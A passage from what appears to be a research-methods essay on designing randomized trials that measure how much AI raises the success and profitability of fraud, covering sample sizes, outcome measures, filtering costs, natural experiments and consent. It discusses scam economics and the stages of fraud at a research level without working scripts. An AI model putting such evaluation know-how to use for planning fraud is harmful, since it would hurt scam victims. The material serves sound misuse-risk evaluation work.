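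People in the control group can also use AI against the rules, which shrinks the measured effect. In the biology trial, 4 of the 76 people in the web-search arm admitted to using AI occasionally. Suppose AI raises the response rate to a scam from 5% to 7.5%, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm's rate would then be 5.5%, and the measured gain would be 2 percentage points instead of 2.5. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, including locked-down laptops and an amnesty in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Their interviewees also wanted AI companies to keep the model fixed during a study. One had noticed that the same model was refusing far more requests than when the team began planning.

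### Who should take part

On the easiest challenge in the cybersecurity trial, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically skilled people. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited because most of their estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first steps, which suggests AI helped them get started and keep going.

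A fraud study needs novices to measure how far AI lowers the barrier to entry, and skilled people to measure how much labour it saves an established operation. The study could use telephone sales staff, or the security testers whom companies hire to send practice phishing emails, in place of experienced scammers. Estimating uplift in the fifth year also requires participants who have practised with AI for much longer than the four hours of training that the biology novices received.

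Former offenders and fraud investigators are more useful as advisers than as participants. They can tell researchers which steps take the most time and whether a task is realistic. A study also shouldn't give former offenders practice with better tools.

Students are easy to recruit as the targets in a trial but usually have little money to steal, so a trial should include older people, people with savings, and speakers of languages that foreign scammers used to find difficult.

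### What to count as success

Researchers have measured outcomes ranging from whether a chatbot will answer to something close to a payment. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model compliance | The AI doesn't refuse | Whether the answer is any use |
| Quality ratings | Experts consider the output usable | Whether targets respond to it |
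| Clicks or replies | Targets engage | Whether they would pay |
| Simulated payment | Targets part with something like money | Whether filters or banks would stop the attempt, and what it costs |
| Cost per simulated payment after realistic filtering | What each success costs the offender | Cash-out and punishment |

Studies in biology suggest that the weaker outcomes can mislead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, many of them exam-style questions. AI multiplied their accuracy by 4.16, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In the physical laboratory, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by only about 1.4, with a range that included no effect. The tasks and models differed, but a large gain on written questions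 need not carry over to practical work.

People's opinions of AI can also mislead, so an uplift study can't use ratings in place of payments. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a £97 lottery and were asked how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. This doesn't show that AI scams fail, because a scammer pushes much harder than an adviser.

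Filtering can even reverse a result. In this invented example, people who receive the AI messages are as likely to pay as people who receive the human ones, but platforms detect the AI accounts sooner.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing one message | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Cost of accounts, per message | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Messages blocked | 20% | 40% |
| Recipients who try to pay | 1% | 1% |
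| Payments blocked by the bank | 30% | 30% |
| Cost per payment, counting only writing | $100 | $5 |
| Cost per payment, counting everything | $250 | $393 |

Researchers who measured only writing costs would conclude that AI made each successful fraud 95% cheaper, when it made each one 57% more expensive. To measure blocking, researchers can send unaltered messages to their own test accounts and ask a bank to run simulated payments through its fraud checks.

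An uplift study should also account for dropouts, because a real target who loses interest is a failed attempt. In the week-long chat trial by Gressel and colleagues, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew for lack of time or interest. If all ten would have ignored the final request, the AI's success rate falls from 46% to about 31%, and the human's from 18% to about 13%.

### Where each measurement enters the profit formula

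The inputs to the profit formula are the success rate, take, cash-out fee, cost and expected penalty. The table shows where a study's measurements enter the formula.

| What to record | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Hours and money spent on each stage | Cost, with hours kept separate from the wage |
| Time spent on setup | Cost for beginners, spread over the few attempts they make |
| Skill needed | The wage, and the number of people able to take part |
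| Success and amount paid, by type of victim | Success rate and take |
| Blocking rate | Success rate, plus the cost of replacing lost accounts |
| Performance after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Whether success rate and cost stay the same at volume |
| How likely participants think punishment is | Punishment risk, as a beginner sees it |
| Stages left untested | A range for each missing term |

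Researchers should record hours for every participant, including those who give up. In the cybersecurity trial, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. That figure excludes people who never finished. AI may have helped some slower people finish, which would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

The number of messages sent matters because a message that fools the first 50 people may fail on the next 5,000, once filters recognise it. Sperisen and colleagues argue that cybersecurity tests now need active defenders for a similar reason. A fraud trial could let a mail provider update its filters while messages are being sent.

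Leaving a stage of the fraud untested weakens some conclusions more than others. Suppose nobody knows whether banks let through 30% or 90% of the payments that victims try to make. If AI doesn't change that share, it cancels out of the ratio of success rates with and without AI. Profit still depends on it, because revenue could differ by a factor of three while costs stay the same.

### How many people a trial needs

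If a share p₁ of targets responds without AI and a share p₂ responds with it, a trial needs approximately

**people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To detect a rise in responses from 5% to 7.5%, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0694) ÷ 0.000625, or about 1,470 people per arm.

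| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 50 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |

Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning for the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. That may suit weapons research, but fraud studies need to detect much smaller effects, because a 20% rise would cost victims billions. They also recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter limit on false alarms, 0.5% for new causal claims. Meeting both standards would raise the required sample size from 1,470 to about 3,700. For estimating losses, the width of the estimated range matters more than whether the result passes either threshold.

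Measuring payments takes far more people than measuring responses because a trial's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of successes. To detect a 50% increase, the arm without AI needs roughly 75 successes. At a 5% response rate, that takes about 1,500 people, but if one attempt in a thousand ends in payment, it takes more than 75,000.

A staged design avoids this by testing each step separately. Suppose 5% of targets reply, 20% of those agree to pay, and 10% of the agreed payments reach the offender, so that 0.1% of targets lose money. Detecting a rise in the reply rate from 5% to 7.5% requires 1,470 targets per arm. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of repliers who agree to pay requires 290 repliers per arm. Bank records can supply the rate for the last step. However, 1,470 targets produce only about 70 to 110 repliers, so researchers have to recruit extra people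 for the conversation stage, and those people may be more or less trusting than real repliers.

Trials that use human callers need even larger samples, because some callers are better than others. Suppose ten callers in each arm approach 147 people each, and differences between callers explain 2% of the variation in results. The required sample is then 1 + 146 × 0.02, or about 3.9, times as large, which means around 39 callers per arm.

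All of these calculations depend on guessing the rate without AI, and experts guess badly. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the web-search arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish. So few people in either arm finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Finding no significant difference was therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming no effect show that the plausible range excludes every effect large enough to matter.

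Recording intermediate steps provided some additional information. The AI arm had a higher completion rate than the control arm on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In fraud, a scammer earns nothing from a conversation that gets further but ends without payment, so such progress matters mainly as a sign that people might succeed with more time.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should seek rich description instead of statistical power. This is good advice for a pilot, which has to discover where people get stuck. But estimating losses eventually requires a number, which a description of how people use AI doesn't provide.

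### Why a trial can't measure entry into crime

A trial can't measure how many people AI would draw into fraud, because its participants have already agreed to take part, know they are breaking no law, and are paid by the researchers. It might show that AI turns a beginner's expected loss of $4 per attempt into a profit of $19, as in the worked estimate, but not whether 30 people or 3,000 would start committing fraud as a result.

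Asking participants whether they would commit fraud for that profit wouldn't reliably show how many would do it, since their answers have no consequences and few people would admit to it. The early gains in the cybersecurity trial are about as close as an experiment can get to measuring this. If AI makes beginners less likely to give up, more of those who try fraud may stick with it. But the number who try depends on their other earnings, their fear of prison and their conscience, which researchers can't ethically manipulate.

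### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Prices can show where AI is changing a criminal market. If AI increases thefts, it should raise the price of whatever is scarce and lower the price of whatever it replaces.

| Price | Likely effect of AI | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Money mules' share of each transfer | Up, if more stolen money needs moving | Banks closing mule accounts |
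| Identities for social media accounts | Up, if offenders make more attempts | Stricter checks by platforms |
| Wages for people who chat with victims | Down if AI replaces them, up if it makes each worker more profitable | Police raids, supply of forced labour |
| Ready-made scripts and fake websites | Down, if AI can produce them | Fashions in scams |

No single price is conclusive, but the combination can help. If mules' fees rise while banks are closing no more accounts than before, offenders are probably trying to move more money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues what they paid for identities and websites. Asking the same questions every year would produce a price series, which is more useful than one-off figures or the asking prices on criminal forums.

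Staggered releases offer another comparison. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought researchers were neglecting them, even though companies often release products in phases. Phasing by country works poorly for fraud because scammers use VPNs. Phasing by language is more promising. If a convincing AI voice arrives in Danish a year before Finnish, a VPN won't help anyone use it on Finnish victims. A company that can't introduce a new safeguard for all its users at once could also randomise the order and compare scam reports between the groups.

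Chatbot outages provide quicker but narrower evidence. Suppose a messaging platform normally sees 10,000 scam messages an hour, but only 8,000 while a popular chatbot is down for three hours. Over the next three hours, it sees 11,000 an hour. Scammers sent 6,000 fewer messages during the outage but made up 3,000 of them afterward, so the net reduction was 3,000. Scams that rarely involve AI could serve as the comparison group. Even then, the result would only show how offenders cope without one chatbot for a few hours. Over a year, they would find a substitute or hire more people.

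Banks and platforms hold data that trials lack, including how much scammers steal, the blocking rate and how long mule accounts stay open. Linking bank and platform data would be the most valuable step, because researchers could then follow a scam from its first message to the transfer. Bank data would still miss cryptocurrency sent from elsewhere and victims who never complain.

Interviews with offenders can supply the number of attempts. Researchers could ask, "How many conversations did you handle each day before and after you started using ChatGPT?" The answers would replace one of the most uncertain guesses in the estimate. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed included 115 low-level workers, who know about conversations but rarely see the accounts, and 30 managers, money launderers and other senior people, who are better sources on costs. Many interviewees were trafficking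 survivors, so the researchers made no recordings and spoke only to people who were physically safe.

### Consent, simulated money and publication

People who know that a scam is coming behave differently, so realistic trials usually involve some deception. Heiding and colleagues didn't tell participants that their clicks would be tracked, and explained everything afterwards. Bhatti and colleagues didn't deceive participants or ask them for money or data, which made the study safer but left it unable to measure payment. A compromise is to get people's consent in advance to receive simulated scams at unannounced times over several months, because many will stop watching for them in that time.

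Longer conversations need closer supervision. In the week-long trial, Gressel and colleagues screened people for severe distress, had staff read the chats twice a day, and set rules for stopping. At the end, they told participants that one of their partners had been an AI and offered to delete their data. Researchers should quickly debrief anyone who has "paid", because believing you have lost money is distressing even when you haven't.

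The money should come from the researchers, never from a participant's account. One option is to give each participant $50 to keep or spend, have the simulated scammer ask for it, and return anything they hand over. A lottery like the one in the charity experiment puts more at stake for the same budget, because researchers pay only the winners. People may be less careful with a windfall than with their savings, so simulated payments probably overstate how often scams succeed. Simulated payment pages shouldn't store passwords or card numbers, and people who play offenders shouldn't keep the tools afterward.

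Researchers disagree about how much to publish. Mai and colleagues withheld their detailed account of how AI could help at each stage of a fraud. Squire published every prompt, arguing that the scam was already well known and that nobody could repeat the test without the prompts. Both choices seem right for the material involved. An estimator needs sample sizes, hours, costs, success rates and blocking rates, which do little to help a fraudster. Working scripts and ways past a bank's checks would lower an offender's costs, so researchers should share them only with people who need them to verify the work. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication, although two of the study's funders also had a representative on it.

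### A checklist for published claims

1. What did the comparison group have: nothing, web search or an older AI model?
2. Which model did the researchers test, when, and with which safeguards?
3. Did the outcome involve money, or only answers, ratings or clicks?
4. Did the messages and payments have to get past realistic filters?
5. Did the researchers count everyone who started, including those who dropped out?
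6. How small an effect could the study have detected, and how wide is the range around its result?
7. Did the researchers report hours separately from the wage they assumed?
8. Which stages did they leave out, and what did they assume about them?
9. If the claim is about total losses, what evidence does it give on the number of attempts and new offenders?
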